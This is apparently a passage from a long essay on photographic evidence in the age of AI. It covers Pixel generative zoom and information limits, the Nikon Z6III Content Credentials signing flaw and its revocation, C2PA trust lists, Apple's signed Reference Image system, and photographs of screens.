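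The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, extends the zoom to 120x with a brighter telephoto camera, and Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* confirms that generative AI still rebuilds the picture past 30x. For *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) used the phone for a week in Delhi. He could barely make out the sign on a small stone building across a large park, and the phone made the lettering readable. It also drew a faint pattern in the building's window panes, but he found no pattern when he walked over. In dim light, the phone turned the text on a can across the room into "absolute gibberish" and did no better with a road sign.

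A year of development, a better lens and a newer chip produced a longer zoom with much the same pattern of success and failure. This is unsurprising, because part of the problem is not a fault in the model.

### What software can't add

Information theory gives an exact limit. Let $S$ be the scene, $X$ everything the phone recorded of it, and $Y$ the finished picture. The mutual information $I(S;X)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $S$ on average. Hold the model's training fixed. Then

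$$I(S;Y)\le I(S;X).$$

The proof is short. The information that $X$ and $Y$ together carry about the scene can be split up in two ways:

$$I(S;X)+I(S;Y\mid X)=I(S;Y)+I(S;X\mid Y).$$

Once the sensor's data are known, the finished picture depends only on the model and perhaps on some random numbers, neither of which has any further connection with the scene. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows. Processing can preserve or lose information about the scene, but can't add any. Google's *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3* made the same point in 2018, when the company was promoting its burst method against rival software. It argued that learned upscalers could synthesize certain textures but "cannot recover natural high-resolution details".

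Software can still guess missing detail correctly more often than chance. Suppose a distant house number ends in either 3 or 8, the blur is so heavy that both would give exactly the same sensor data, and 70% of the doors that produce this blur have a 3. Software that always draws a 3 is right 70% of the time, and software that picks at random in those proportions is right $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time. Both beat a coin toss, but $I(S;Y)$ is zero in both cases because the software would draw a 3 or an 8 just as often whichever digit was on the door. An investigator trying to identify the house learns nothing from the picture beyond the fact that 3s are more common.

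The condition about training explains the Moon. A model's training can contain information about parts of a scene that don't change, so if we ask about the Moon's surface in general, a Samsung picture may tell us more than the sensor recorded. We can remove that advantage by splitting the scene into a permanent part $P$ and whatever is peculiar to tonight, $T$. With the training still fixed,

$$I(T;Y\mid P)\le I(T;X\mid P).$$

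Even if the network reproduces the Moon's craters accurately, its output can contain no more information about last night's impact than the sensor recorded. Most photographic evidence concerns $T$, which includes events like that impact, rather than permanent features like the location of the crater Tycho.

The inequality limits how much information the file contains, but people don't extract all of that information by eye. Bhutani could barely make out the metal lettering he photographed from where he stood, but the sensor probably recorded enough to determine what the letters were. Software that uses this data to make the word legible adds no information, but it still helps the viewer. The same is true of the stain on the hotel. A viewer can't tell from the finished picture alone whether the software has made recorded detail easier to see, as in these cases, or added detail the sensor did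 not record, as with the house number.

### Plausible mistakes

A zoom model starts from a picture, without a verbal prompt, so its mistakes roughly meet Walton's likeness condition. It confuses things that look alike when blurred. From far enough away, for example, a row of windows looks a little like a line of writing.

The model then selects among the candidates according to what was common in its training pictures. In good light, few candidates fit the blur, so the choice hardly matters. As the light fades, more of them fit, and the result depends less on the sensor and more on the prior, as it did for the brick wall at night. An unusual surname on a doorbell may become a more common one, or marks that only resemble lettering. The mistakes therefore tend to replace unusual details with common ones, which is a problem because people who study a photograph closely are often looking for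 something out of place.

As in the low-light picture where an "i" became an "l", the viewer no longer has blur as a sign that the detail is unreliable. Gibberish on a can and a jet with a detached engine are obvious errors, but the false pattern in the window panes was not. Bhutani discovered it only because he could walk across the park to check.

### The defence from Google's camera team

Reynolds doesn't regard any of this as a break with earlier cameras. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," he told Johnson. An artefact is a visible flaw introduced by processing, and phone cameras have always produced them. Software that estimates missing colours can put rainbow fringes on a striped shirt. Sharpening puts pale halos round dark edges, and strong noise reduction makes grass look like felt. Engineers find these flaws and reduce them in later versions, and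 Reynolds expects to treat a diffusion model the same way.

Samsung's Moon photographs support Reynolds's defence. Samsung apparently used an ordinary sharpening network, not a diffusion model, yet the network drew craters on a grey square, while Google's diffusion model preserved a real stain on a wall. The type of algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how far a picture depends on the scene, and a rule that rejected everything generative and accepted everything else would get these two cases backwards. Unlike Samsung, Google also keeps the original, leaves people unaltered and labels the result. At 100x, the alternative is a smear, which Johnson calls "hot garbage", rather than a sharp, truthful photograph.

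The weak point is Reynolds's next claim, that a diffusion model is "pretty good at killing the artifacts". Viewers can recognise halos and smears as flaws and discount that part of the picture. If a model removes every visible flaw but the picture contains no more information than before, viewers lose that warning. The new artefacts are a problem for evidence because they look like real details.

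Reynolds also maintains that nothing about the feature "changes what you're expecting from a camera". But *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom*, on Google's own shop, says that photography on the Pixel 10 Pro is no longer just about enhancing photos but about "intelligently creating them". After a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, owners of the new Pixel 11 Pro posted remarkably crisp pictures of it on Reddit, and other users mocked them for days. Kellen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature*, thinks many of the owners hadn't known that the phone had partly generated the pictures. The edge of the Earth's shadow was specific to that night and broad enough for the sensor to record, but the fine detail around it was the sort of detail a model supplies.

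### One label for the whole picture

The Pixel 10 Pro attaches a Content Credential to these pictures that labels them "edited with AI tools". Google Photos puts a small magnifying glass with an AI sparkle on the thumbnail. The label is accurate and much better than none. Reynolds says Google also labels ordinary photographs to avoid the "implied truth effect", in which people assume an unlabelled picture is authentic because other pictures carry an AI label.

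But "edited with AI tools" would equally describe a photograph from which somebody had erased a bystander. The label covers the whole picture, so it would be the same for Bhutani's kind of picture, in which the lettering was right and the window panes were wrong, and for the can, where nothing legible survived. The second Android Authority writer asked how an average user could know which parts of a photo AI had touched. Regions of interest can answer that when the phone has edited only the area around a person, since the software could mark the person as untouched. They can't do much for the rest, because the stain and the invented texture of the wall around it occupy the same few pixels.

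The IPTC vocabulary works even less well for Moon photographs. Its computationalCapture value covers automatic merging with non-generative AI, so if Samsung's network counts as non-generative, a Moon photograph with imported craters could carry the same value as an accurate photograph of a sofa. The hotel photograph, which shows a real stain, would carry a generative value.

A phone could more usefully record the zoom factor and the number of detectors in the crop, so that an expert could judge how little the sensor had recorded. It could also run the model several times with different random numbers and save a map of where the results differed, as the eight faces did. The map would miss any guessed detail that stayed the same from run to run, and Samsung's network might have drawn the same craters on the grey square every time.

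Google has already built part of a better remedy. The phone saves the picture as it was before the diffusion step, and C2PA's records can link a finished file to its source as an ingredient. If the enhanced version always carried a signed copy of the original crop, anyone could compare the two and see that the lettering on the can had been a grey smudge. Without that link, the original stays on the owner's phone, and the version that circulates is usually the one with the added detail.

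## Cameras that signed pictures they had not taken

A signed copy of the original helps a viewer judge an AI-zoomed picture only if the phone never signs anything its own sensor didn't record. In September 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon camera already on sale would sign pictures it had not taken.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. With this update, the Z6III became the first Nikon camera to work with the Nikon Authenticity Service, which uses the C2PA standard. Owners had to register with Nikon's cloud service, apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) said the signed records would let them "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

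According to a footnote in Nikon's announcement, the camera would not attach a record to a picture edited in the camera. So the engineers had thought of at least one way for a file to leave the camera without coming straight from the sensor, but they seem to have overlooked another. The Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode, the digital version of exposing the same piece of film twice. About a week after the update, the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that this mode could use a picture from elsewhere, and that the camera would sign the result as its own.

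PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* shows Horshack's first demonstration, a picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" A second Z6III, which had no certificate, had taken the picture, and the camera that signed it added nothing visible. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool still accepted the file. Horshack hadn't broken any cryptography, since the camera had signed the picture with its own key.

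Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors published the company's notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). In the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform. Unlike his first picture, which was a photograph of a graphic he had made on a computer, this one was not a photograph.

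The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* quotes Nikon's warning in the email that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon promised to announce on its website when the service resumed. The service was still disabled almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

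The German technology site heise thinks the damage was probably minor, because few people used Content Credentials at the time (heise online's *Photo news*). That is plausible but hard to confirm, since a successful forgery would have looked like any other signed Nikon picture.

### Why some tools went on accepting the files

Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it before its expiry date. This doesn't change the files the camera has already signed, so a verification tool can detect a revocation only by checking for it. C2PA's software kit can run this check, but the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures correctly failed verification. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to make it the default.

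The default reflects the standard itself, which makes revocation checks optional. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) explains that C2PA did this out of concern for privacy. C2PA only allows a tool to check a certificate by asking the certificate authority about it over the internet. The authority then learns that somebody at a certain internet address is looking at a file signed with that certificate, which could matter if the file is a leaked photograph. Alternatively, the authority could publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, which each tool would download and search privately. C2PA forbids such lists, although Golaszewski and colleagues consider them much better for privacy. Their criticism seems right, at least where the lists are short enough to download.

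They also put a picture that Horshack's camera had signed through two tools that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. This was months after the revocation. Adobe's tool reported a valid signature, another called Verifieddit reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (They date the revocation to November 2025, whereas PetaPixel described it in September as already done.)

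According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists*, time-stamps let tools accept signatures made before a revocation or an expiry date. This is sensible if a thief steals a key on a known date, because the owner's earlier signatures are still good. But the Z6III had the flaw from the day its signing function arrived, so a file signed and time-stamped on 1 September would pass this check whatever it showed. Nikon could exclude that file only by backdating the revocation to the function's launch, which would also exclude every genuine picture. The date may not be reliable either, since Golaszewski and colleagues found that somebody could replace a file's time-stamp without the checking tools detecting it.

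### Trust lists and assurance levels

For several years C2PA had only an interim trust list, which determined whose signatures its public checking site showed as valid. It froze that list on 1 January 2026. To get certificates under the official list, a camera maker now has to go through the conformance programme, which requires it to sign a legal agreement with C2PA, explain how its product generates and stores keys, and describe the protections against misuse.

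The programme then assigns the product one of the two current assurance levels as its maximum. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines the level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs "reflect its intended behavior". This offers limited reassurance, because Nikon did intend its multiple-exposure mode to combine pictures and the camera to sign what came out of its shooting modes. Nobody intended the two functions to work together as they did, but a reviewer who asked only whether an attacker could steal the key or alter the software would have had no reason to try them together.

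It is also unclear how closely anyone examines the products. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme, says that participants in the first phase vouch for their own compliance, because audits are complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA says that the certificate authority analyses a product's design and the state of its security at the time it issues a certificate. But Golaszewski and colleagues, who studied an early version, conclude that the programme certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". The claim about requirements is too strong for cameras, since C2PA publishes security requirements for products that sign, and elsewhere the critics limit this complaint to tools that check signatures. Their point about technical review is more serious, because a written description of the Z6III might well have looked fine.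 The heise column suggests that camera companies test each other's new software for such gaps before release, which seems sensible, since one photographer found this gap in about a week.

Google's Pixel 10 is an example of the higher level. The phone generates its own signing keys and protects them with a dedicated security chip. When it requests a certificate, the hardware provides evidence that the request comes from a genuine copy of the camera app on a secure device, without identifying the user. Google acknowledges that any signed claim still depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

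A Pixel phone signs each picture with a new key, so nobody can tell from the keys that two pictures came from the same phone. This protects someone who posts family photographs under her own name and pictures of a protest anonymously. But it also makes revocation less useful. Nikon could disown everything a camera had signed by withdrawing that camera's certificate, but if a Pixel signed a false picture, that picture's certificate wouldn't help anyone find the phone's other pictures.

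Protecting the signing key in hardware wouldn't have prevented Nikon's failure, because nobody had stolen a key. The camera itself signed a picture it hadn't taken. Signing nearer the sensor, as Apple now does, should leave fewer places where an outside picture can get in. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) showed that a phone camera app with the highest assurance rating, Level 2, could also be made to sign a generated image. A signature from a Level 2 product therefore deserves more trust than one from a product with weaker protection, but it can't settle a dispute about an important picture by itself.

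### The maker's word

C2PA describes the assertions in a record as "statements (of fact) made by the signer or other actors". When a camera signs automatically, it is less clear who is making the statement, since nobody at Nikon looked at the picture of the pug before the camera signed it. Nikon is best understood as having made a general statement in advance, by designing the signing function and issuing the certificates, that its cameras had taken any picture they signed. Sony currently makes a similar promise, that its signature "creates a reliable record that the photo was captured with a camera".

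A viewer who relies on such a promise is relying on testimony, which philosophers have usually contrasted with photographs. In *Photographically Based Knowledge* (2013), Dan Cavedon-Taylor argued that photographs give us perceptual knowledge, which we get by looking, while handmade pictures give us testimonial knowledge, which we get from what other people tell us. We can see in a photograph that a defendant has a beard, but to learn it from a courtroom sketch we have to take the artist's word. Cavedon-Taylor thinks this difference explains why photographs are a more useful source of knowledge than handmade pictures.

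But a viewer can use a photograph this way only if she recognises it as one. If she relies on a Content Credential for that, she takes the manufacturer's word that the picture came from a camera. That does not make everything she learns from the picture testimony. If she counts four cars parked in a flooded street, she learns the number from the picture, because Nikon makes no claim about it. Similarly, a woman who has only her optician's word that her new glasses are good still sees the street through them. The court artist, however, in effect vouches for every button she draws.

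The camera maker vouches for only one fact about a signed photograph, but the viewer's confidence in all the others depends on that one. If the maker turns out to be incompetent, the viewer has reason to doubt everything the photograph shows.

Unlike a photograph, the maker's signed statement that a picture is a photograph also depends on what somebody believed. Nikon's engineers apparently believed that no outside picture could reach the point where the camera signs. As long as they believed this, the camera would have attached the same statement to a photograph of a real street and to a generated picture of one. A photograph can therefore pass the belief test even though the signed statement about it fails that test.

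The conformance programme is supposed to give viewers independent support for the maker's word, but to the extent that it relies on self-assertion, that support comes partly from the maker. Some of what a checking tool displays may not come from the maker at all. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, in a part of the file that Google leaves outside the signature's protection, and a conforming tool displayed the false location without any warning.

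### Credentials that are right by luck

Anyone who concluded from the credential that a Nikon Z6III had taken the "Hacked by Horshack!" picture was right, because Horshack's other Z6III had taken it. But the signing camera would also have produced a valid signature for an AI-generated picture. Philosophers mostly agree that a true belief of this sort isn't knowledge. The standard example is someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right.

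The case of an honest owner is harder. Suppose she photographed a flooded street in the first week of September 2025, and the camera signed the photograph as Nikon had intended. A reader who trusted the credential would have had a true belief, but couldn't have distinguished this credential from a false one. Alvin Goldman discussed a similar case, in which a driver sees a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a front.

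In that first week there were hardly any false Nikon credentials, so the reader probably knew that a camera had taken the picture. Once news of the flaw spread, she had less reason to believe this, although the photograph had not changed. The risk also depends on the subject, since people are more likely to forge a signed photograph of a minister taking a bribe than one of a heron.

A picture editor doesn't have to decide what counts as knowledge. She can ask how far the credential should change her mind. If $S$ is the presence of a valid signature, then

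$$\frac{P(\text{captured}\mid S)}{P(\text{generated}\mid S)}=\frac{P(\text{captured})}{P(\text{generated})}\times\frac{P(S\mid\text{captured})}{P(S\mid\text{generated})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts with even odds that a camera took the picture, and that one in a hundred captured pictures of this kind has a valid signature. If only one in a million generated pictures has a valid signature, finding one raises the odds to 10,000 to 1. If a flaw lets one in a thousand generated pictures have a valid signature, the odds are only 10 to 1. The credential is still evidence at those odds, and would be enough for a picture of a heron, but few editors would accuse a minister on the strength of it.

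### After the revocation

When Nikon revoked its certificates, it removed one reason to think that a particular photograph was real, without giving any reason to think it was false. The editor should therefore judge the picture as she would have without the credential, using the photographer's account, other pictures of the street and perhaps the raw file. But if a tool displays only "invalid", she may easily conclude that the picture is fake.

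An unaltered picture can also fail a signature check. Golaszewski and colleagues cite one from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. A useful tool would show the viewer whether a certificate had expired, its issuer had revoked it, or someone had altered the picture.

Many people will never hear of a revocation, because a checking tool gives an answer only when someone uses it and can't alert people who saw a tick the month before. Gilbert Harman described a similar case in *Thought* (1973). A woman reads an accurate newspaper report of an assassination, unaware that officials have since denied it and that everyone around her has heard the denial. Harman thought that she doesn't know about the assassination, even though her belief is true and came from a good source. By the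 same reasoning, Nikon's email could have stopped an editor from knowing that a genuine photograph was genuine, even if she never read the email. This seems harsh on an ordinary reader but more reasonable for an editor, whose job includes keeping track of such notices.

The honest owners lost the most. The heise column cites Michael Hußmann of the magazine *Docma*, who points out that a camera can document that it took a picture only once, when it saves the file. If the owner who photographed the flooded street signed her picture again today, the new signature would show that the file exists now but couldn't restore the camera's record of having taken it.

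## Apple's signed sensor data

The Z6III signed whatever its shooting modes produced, so Horshack only had to find a mode that accepted an outside image. Apple's Reference Image feature moves signing into the sensor, which leaves far fewer ways to insert one. The main camera on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September 2026, can sign its readings before any other part of the phone handles them. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers the feature the most reliable way yet to ensure that a photo shows reality.

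### The digital negative

If the resident with the flooded street owned one of these phones, she would have to select Reference mode before taking the picture. The mode is off by default, according to 9to5Mac, which reported on it in August after it appeared in a test version of the iPhone's software.

Apple (2026) describes the next steps in a post by its security and camera engineers. The sensor restarts with a secure boot, in which the hardware checks that the start-up code is genuine before running it. In this mode the sensor's software can't alter the readings, so it doesn't demosaic, brighten or compress them. The sensor immediately signs the readings with a private key that it generated on the factory line and never releases. Apple holds only the matching public key, which it has certified.

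An attacker might take over the phone's operating system, or feed a generated picture into the connection between the sensor and the processor. Neither attack would produce the sensor's signature.

The sensor also signs the technical data it produces. The Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security chip, signs a few other values that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom. Gregory adds that a factory record shows whether the sensor and the chip belong to the same phone, so nobody can pass off one phone's zoom settings as another's. Apple calls the signed bundle a "secure digital negative", after the film negatives people used to consult when they doubted a print.

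### Two limits on the time of capture

Earlier systems took the time from the phone's operating system. Apple considers this inadequate because anyone who controls the operating system can change the time. Reference Image instead gives an earliest and a latest possible time.

Two time-stamps establish the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken. The phone requests a token from Apple's time-stamping service about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. Nobody could have known the token before the service issued it, so a signature that covers both the token and the pixels must be later than the token. After the shot, the phone requests a second time-stamp, which shows that the picture already existed by then. If the first token dates from 14:05 and the second from 14:21, the phone took the picture in those 16 minutes.

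The mode also works offline, but the earliest and latest possible times are then further apart. If the flood had cut off her connection from Monday to Thursday, the record could show only that she took the picture between those days. A dishonest owner could widen this range by keeping the phone offline, but the range would still include the true time. A photograph of last year's flood would have to carry an earliest time from last year, so nobody could use the record to prove that it was taken this week. Reference Image doesn't rely on location, so a genuine picture from this week could still circulate with the wrong town's name.

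### Development on Apple's servers

The resident can't do much with the negative until she has it developed. If she chooses to, her phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers Apple built to process data from people's devices without Apple being able to see it. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and phone are a genuine pair. They then demosaic the picture, adjust its tones and compress it, and Apple's signing service signs the result. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature can't be used to identify the phone or its owner. Afterwards, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless she recovers it.

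The negative is much less private before it is developed. A reader commenting on *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that an undeveloped photo may contain the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. If the resident had zoomed in to keep her window sill and a letter with her address out of the picture, both could still be in the file.

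### Semantic authenticity

Apple set three requirements for the system, including resilience to compromise and privacy. Resilience means that tampering with the sensor or the phone's software shouldn't undermine a picture's authenticity, and that Apple can revoke any false pictures that get through. Privacy means that outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and that nobody, including Apple, sees their contents.

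Apple's most relevant requirement for separating captured from generated images is what it calls semantic authenticity. A reference image must "faithfully show what the sensor captured", and every change between the raw readings and the finished picture must be publicly verifiable. This rules out two simpler designs. In the first, the camera signs only the raw readings, but these must be processed before anyone can view them, and whoever processes them could change the picture. In the second, the camera signs only the finished picture, as earlier systems do, but an attacker could then swap or alter the image at any stage of processing before it is signed. Apple's objection to signing only the finished picture is well founded, since both the Nikon and a phone app with C2PA's highest assurance level signed pictures that no camera had captured.

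The word "semantic" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the system checks the picture's meaning. Apple says the goal is a picture that corresponds to "the scene that was actually photographed", but the requirement only covers what happens from the sensor onward, so a photograph of a screen showing a generated flood would meet it.

Of the four tests, Reference Image most strongly supports the light test. The sensor's signature ties the picture to light that reached that sensor, and the two time-stamps help satisfy the words "on the occasion". Reference Image also supports the belief test, since the resident chooses the view and the moment but can't alter what the sensor recorded. The difference test is harder to meet because the signature covers the sensor's readings, while the viewer sees a picture that software made from them. That software still estimates missing colours and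 adjusts the brightness.

### Whether checkable processing is enough

Since some processing is unavoidable, the useful question is how much it contributes. Publishing the software lets an expert work this out. Let $s$ be some feature of the scene, such as the brightness of a brick, $x_j$ the sensor's signed readings, and $y_i=f_i(x)$ the value of one point in the finished picture. By the chain rule,

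$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial s}=\sum_j\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial s}.$$

The left side is the difference test for that point, which measures how much the picture would change if the scene changed slightly. The first factor on the right depends on the software, and anyone with the software can calculate it. The last factor depends on the lens and the sensor.

In the simplest demosaicing, the green value at a red-filtered point is the average of the four green readings around it. If a pale chip in the wall raised each of those readings by 60 levels, the estimate would also rise by 60. With the network that cleaned the night-time wall, the estimate rose by only about 6, because most of that estimate came from the network's assumptions about bricks. Both values are estimates, but the demosaiced one depends entirely on light from this wall.

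The colour that software estimates from neighbouring detectors can still be wrong. Suppose a shirt has fine black and white stripes, and each stripe falls on exactly one column of light detectors. In the usual filter pattern, the red filters are all in the odd columns, the blue filters are all in the even columns, and the green filters are split equally between them. If the white stripes fall on the odd columns and read 200, and the black stripes read 0, then every red reading is 200 and every blue reading is 0. Simple averaging gives red 200, green 100 and blue 0 everywhere, so the shirt looks orange at normal size. Real lenses blur such fine stripes, and better software reduces the error, but an expert could confirm that the software had run exactly as published and the shirt would still be the wrong colour. This is a likeness error, though, and someone who knows the method can predict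 it.

Public checking lets anyone find out how much a picture depends on the sensor, but it doesn't limit how much the software may add. If Samsung published its Moon network, anyone could verify that the network had generated the craters. Apple's requirement relies on the word "faithfully" to exclude such a network, but Apple doesn't say how to measure faithfulness. Gregory describes the processing as the minimum needed to make the picture viewable, which would be faithful enough for most purposes. A stricter rule could limit how much of any detail may come from a prior.

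Even minimal processing involves choices that change over time. Digital Camera World's *iPhone photos are about to get a lot less noisy* compares the same raw file developed by two versions of Apple's editing software. The newer version brought out clearer detail and removed much of the grain, but softened the picture slightly. Reference Image may use different software, but the comparison shows why no development should be treated as the only correct one. In a dispute over a faint crack in a wall, an expert would need to know which version developed the picture, and would also want the negative.

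### How far outsiders can check the servers

Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that experts can examine the software that develops the negative and verify that the servers don't alter it. In practice this is difficult. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the iPhone software that communicates with the servers. They point out that Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source code and confirm that they get the same program. Apple has also removed function names from the programs it releases, so experts have to work out what each piece of machine code does. These obstacles limit public verification to a small number of specialists with a lot of time.

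Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher called Drinor received $150,000 for discovering a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Flaws of this type let someone reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The discovery shows that the servers can have serious faults and that outsiders can find at least some of them. It doesn't show that anybody could forge a reference image, and Sentry published the report before Reference Image launched.

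An outside auditor also examined Apple's controls over how it sets up these servers, and Apple (2026) published the report. The audit ended in April 2026, so it covers the environment around the development software but not that software's use for photographs.

### Two pictures instead of one label

After development, the resident has her normal photograph, which she can edit, and the reference image, which she can't change. Apple shows them together in the Photos app so that people can compare them.

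For the photograph with the missing tree, a Content Credential could provide a rectangle and the words "removed unwanted content", if the software had recorded them. A reference image would show the tree. The viewer could then see what had changed and decide whether it mattered to her, without needing to know whether the editing tool was generative or whether a company counted the change as minor.

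The two pictures may also be good evidence of different things. Apple tells developers that the usual iPhone photograph is a "multi-frame fused image", but the steps it lists for developing a reference image don't include merging frames. If the reference image is a single exposure, it will be noisier in poor light, so a small chip in a wall might be easier to see in the ordinary photograph. The reference image would be better evidence of what the younger boy on the sofa had in his hand, or whether both boys were laughing at once.

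Comparison works best for objects that someone has added or removed. Differences in colour and brightness are harder to interpret because the reference's tones have been adjusted too. For the pedestrian on the unlit road, neither picture would show what the driver could see. The negative would help, since its raw readings are roughly proportional to the light that reached the sensor and the phone signs the exposure settings. An expert could use the readings and settings to estimate how dark the road was, provided the owner had saved the negative within 30 days.

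The reference image creates a problem for people who edit photographs to protect someone. If a photographer at a protest blurs a bystander's face, the reference image still shows it, so she has to publish the blurred version without proof or reveal the face. Cryptographers have designed ways to produce a signed version with the face covered and the rest intact. This would solve the problem but reintroduce some of the problems of recording edits.

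### Revocation and the private score

Secure hardware can have flaws that its maker can't repair. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one in the start-up code of older iPhones, which an attacker can exploit with physical access to the phone. This flaw doesn't affect the iPhone 18 Pro, but a similar one in a newer chip would matter a great deal, because an owner who wants to forge pictures always has that access.

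Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor. Its private record of which photographs came from which sensor lets it avoid both Nikon's blanket revocation and the difficulty of tracing one Pixel's pictures. Devices check pictures against revocation lists they store themselves, so nobody learns which picture a person is looking at. C2PA forbids such lists. At 16 bytes per entry, a list of a million revoked photographs would take up only 16 megabytes.

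The drawback is that Apple can link a person's photographs, even though outsiders can't. Schneier's summary says that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, and a reader corrects him by quoting Apple's privacy requirement. The reader is right about outsiders, but the revocation service has to be able to link the photographs, and a government might demand its records. Outsiders might also infer links from the revocation lists. If 200 entries appeared on the same day, someone could guess that they came from one phone, unless Apple mixed them with others or spread them out.

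Another of Schneier's readers worries that someone could discredit all of a journalist's evidence by declaring her phone compromised. The cryptography doesn't prevent this, because revocation exists to override a valid signature. A public log with the reason for each revocation would make abuse easier to spot, and it could leave out the photographer's name.

Apple also runs an AI model that scores whether the raw readings look physically like the output of its sensors. According to Gregory, Apple keeps a running score for each sensor and can revoke all of that sensor's images if they drift too far from what Apple's sensors should produce. A running score can detect a forgery method that no single picture reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine pictures score 0 on average with a typical spread of 1, and that a tampered camera's pictures average 0.5. A single score of 0.5 would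 be unremarkable, since it is within the normal spread. But the average of 36 independent scores from an untampered camera has a typical spread of $1/\sqrt{36}$, or about 0.17, so an average of 0.5 would be three times that and unlikely to be chance.

A sensor that had aged badly or spent a summer in a hot car might drift by the same amount without any fraud, and its owner could lose every reference image she had made. Gregory accepts Apple's decision to keep the model secret, because forgers could practise against a published one. That is reasonable, but it means the system has a public part that verifies how Apple developed a picture and a secret part that can disqualify the picture. Apple could let independent examiners measure how often the model is wrong without publishing it.

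### Who can use it, and the relation to C2PA

Reference Image works only on the main camera of two phones, which start at $1,199 and $1,299. Pictures from their telephoto cameras, where software is most likely to add detail, have no reference. It wasn't available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the EU, people could develop and view reference images but couldn't take them with the new phones. The viewing tools Apple announced for other companies' apps run on iPhones, iPads and Macs.

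The mode also suits people who know in advance that they will need proof. An insurance assessor can switch it on before visiting a house, but a passer-by who sees a policeman hit someone will probably just open the camera. Most real photographs will therefore have no reference image. If one in a thousand real photographs has a reference image and no generated picture does, not finding one lowers the odds that a picture is real by only 0.1%, which is no reason for suspicion.

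Apple criticises systems built on C2PA for attaching the record after capture, depending on every program in the editing chain, and tying pictures to a public identity. The first two criticisms are accurate for most products. The third is too broad, because the Pixel uses a new key for each picture. InfoQ reports developers' objection that Reference Image's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. One of Schneier's readers objects that Apple, rather than the photographer, vouches for the picture.

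Apple could have done most of this with C2PA, which would have let other companies' tools read the result, but it would have had to give up its revocation lists or persuade C2PA to allow them. Apple's reference image preserves the original image but doesn't record later edits, while a Content Credential can list the edits but often can't show the image before them. If Apple let photographers attach a reference image to a Content Credential as an ingredient, a newspaper could see the scene as the sensor recorded it and read how the published picture was edited.

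## Photographs of screens and staged scenes

Suppose a manufacturer built a camera that combined Apple's signed sensor readings with C2PA's edit history, and did it without mistakes, so that nobody could steal the camera's key, change its clock or feed it a file. Someone could still open the generated picture of the flooded street on a good monitor, turn off the lights and photograph the monitor so that the picture fills the frame. Engineers call this recapture. The camera would sign a record with the time, 14:05 today, the source value for a camera capture and no edits, and every entry would be true.

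The photograph depends closely on the monitor. If one of the monitor's pixels were dead, the photograph would have a dark speck. But it doesn't depend on any street. Let $s$ be some feature of the street, such as the height of the water, $m$ the brightness of a point on the monitor, and $y$ the brightness of the matching point in the photograph. Then

$$\frac{dy}{ds}=\frac{dy}{dm}\,\frac{dm}{ds}.$$

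A good camera can accurately record a generated picture of a flooded street shown on a screen. But the water in that picture would have been just as high if every street in the world had been dry, so no improvement to the camera can make the photograph evidence of a real flood.

If the monitor had shown the resident's real photograph, the second factor would not have been zero, and the recapture would still have been evidence about her street. When an archivist photographs an old print, the copy loses a little detail but keeps the print's connection to the people in it. Cohen and Meskin allow for this in their thermometer example, where the thermometer carries information about the second room if heat passes between the rooms. Unlike the generated picture, the resident's photograph would connect the monitor to her street in a similar way.

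The light test gives the right answer if we apply it to the street, since the light came from a monitor and not from the scene the picture is said to show. But the test is hard to apply this way because the camera signs the picture before anyone has said what it shows.

### Seeing one picture inside another

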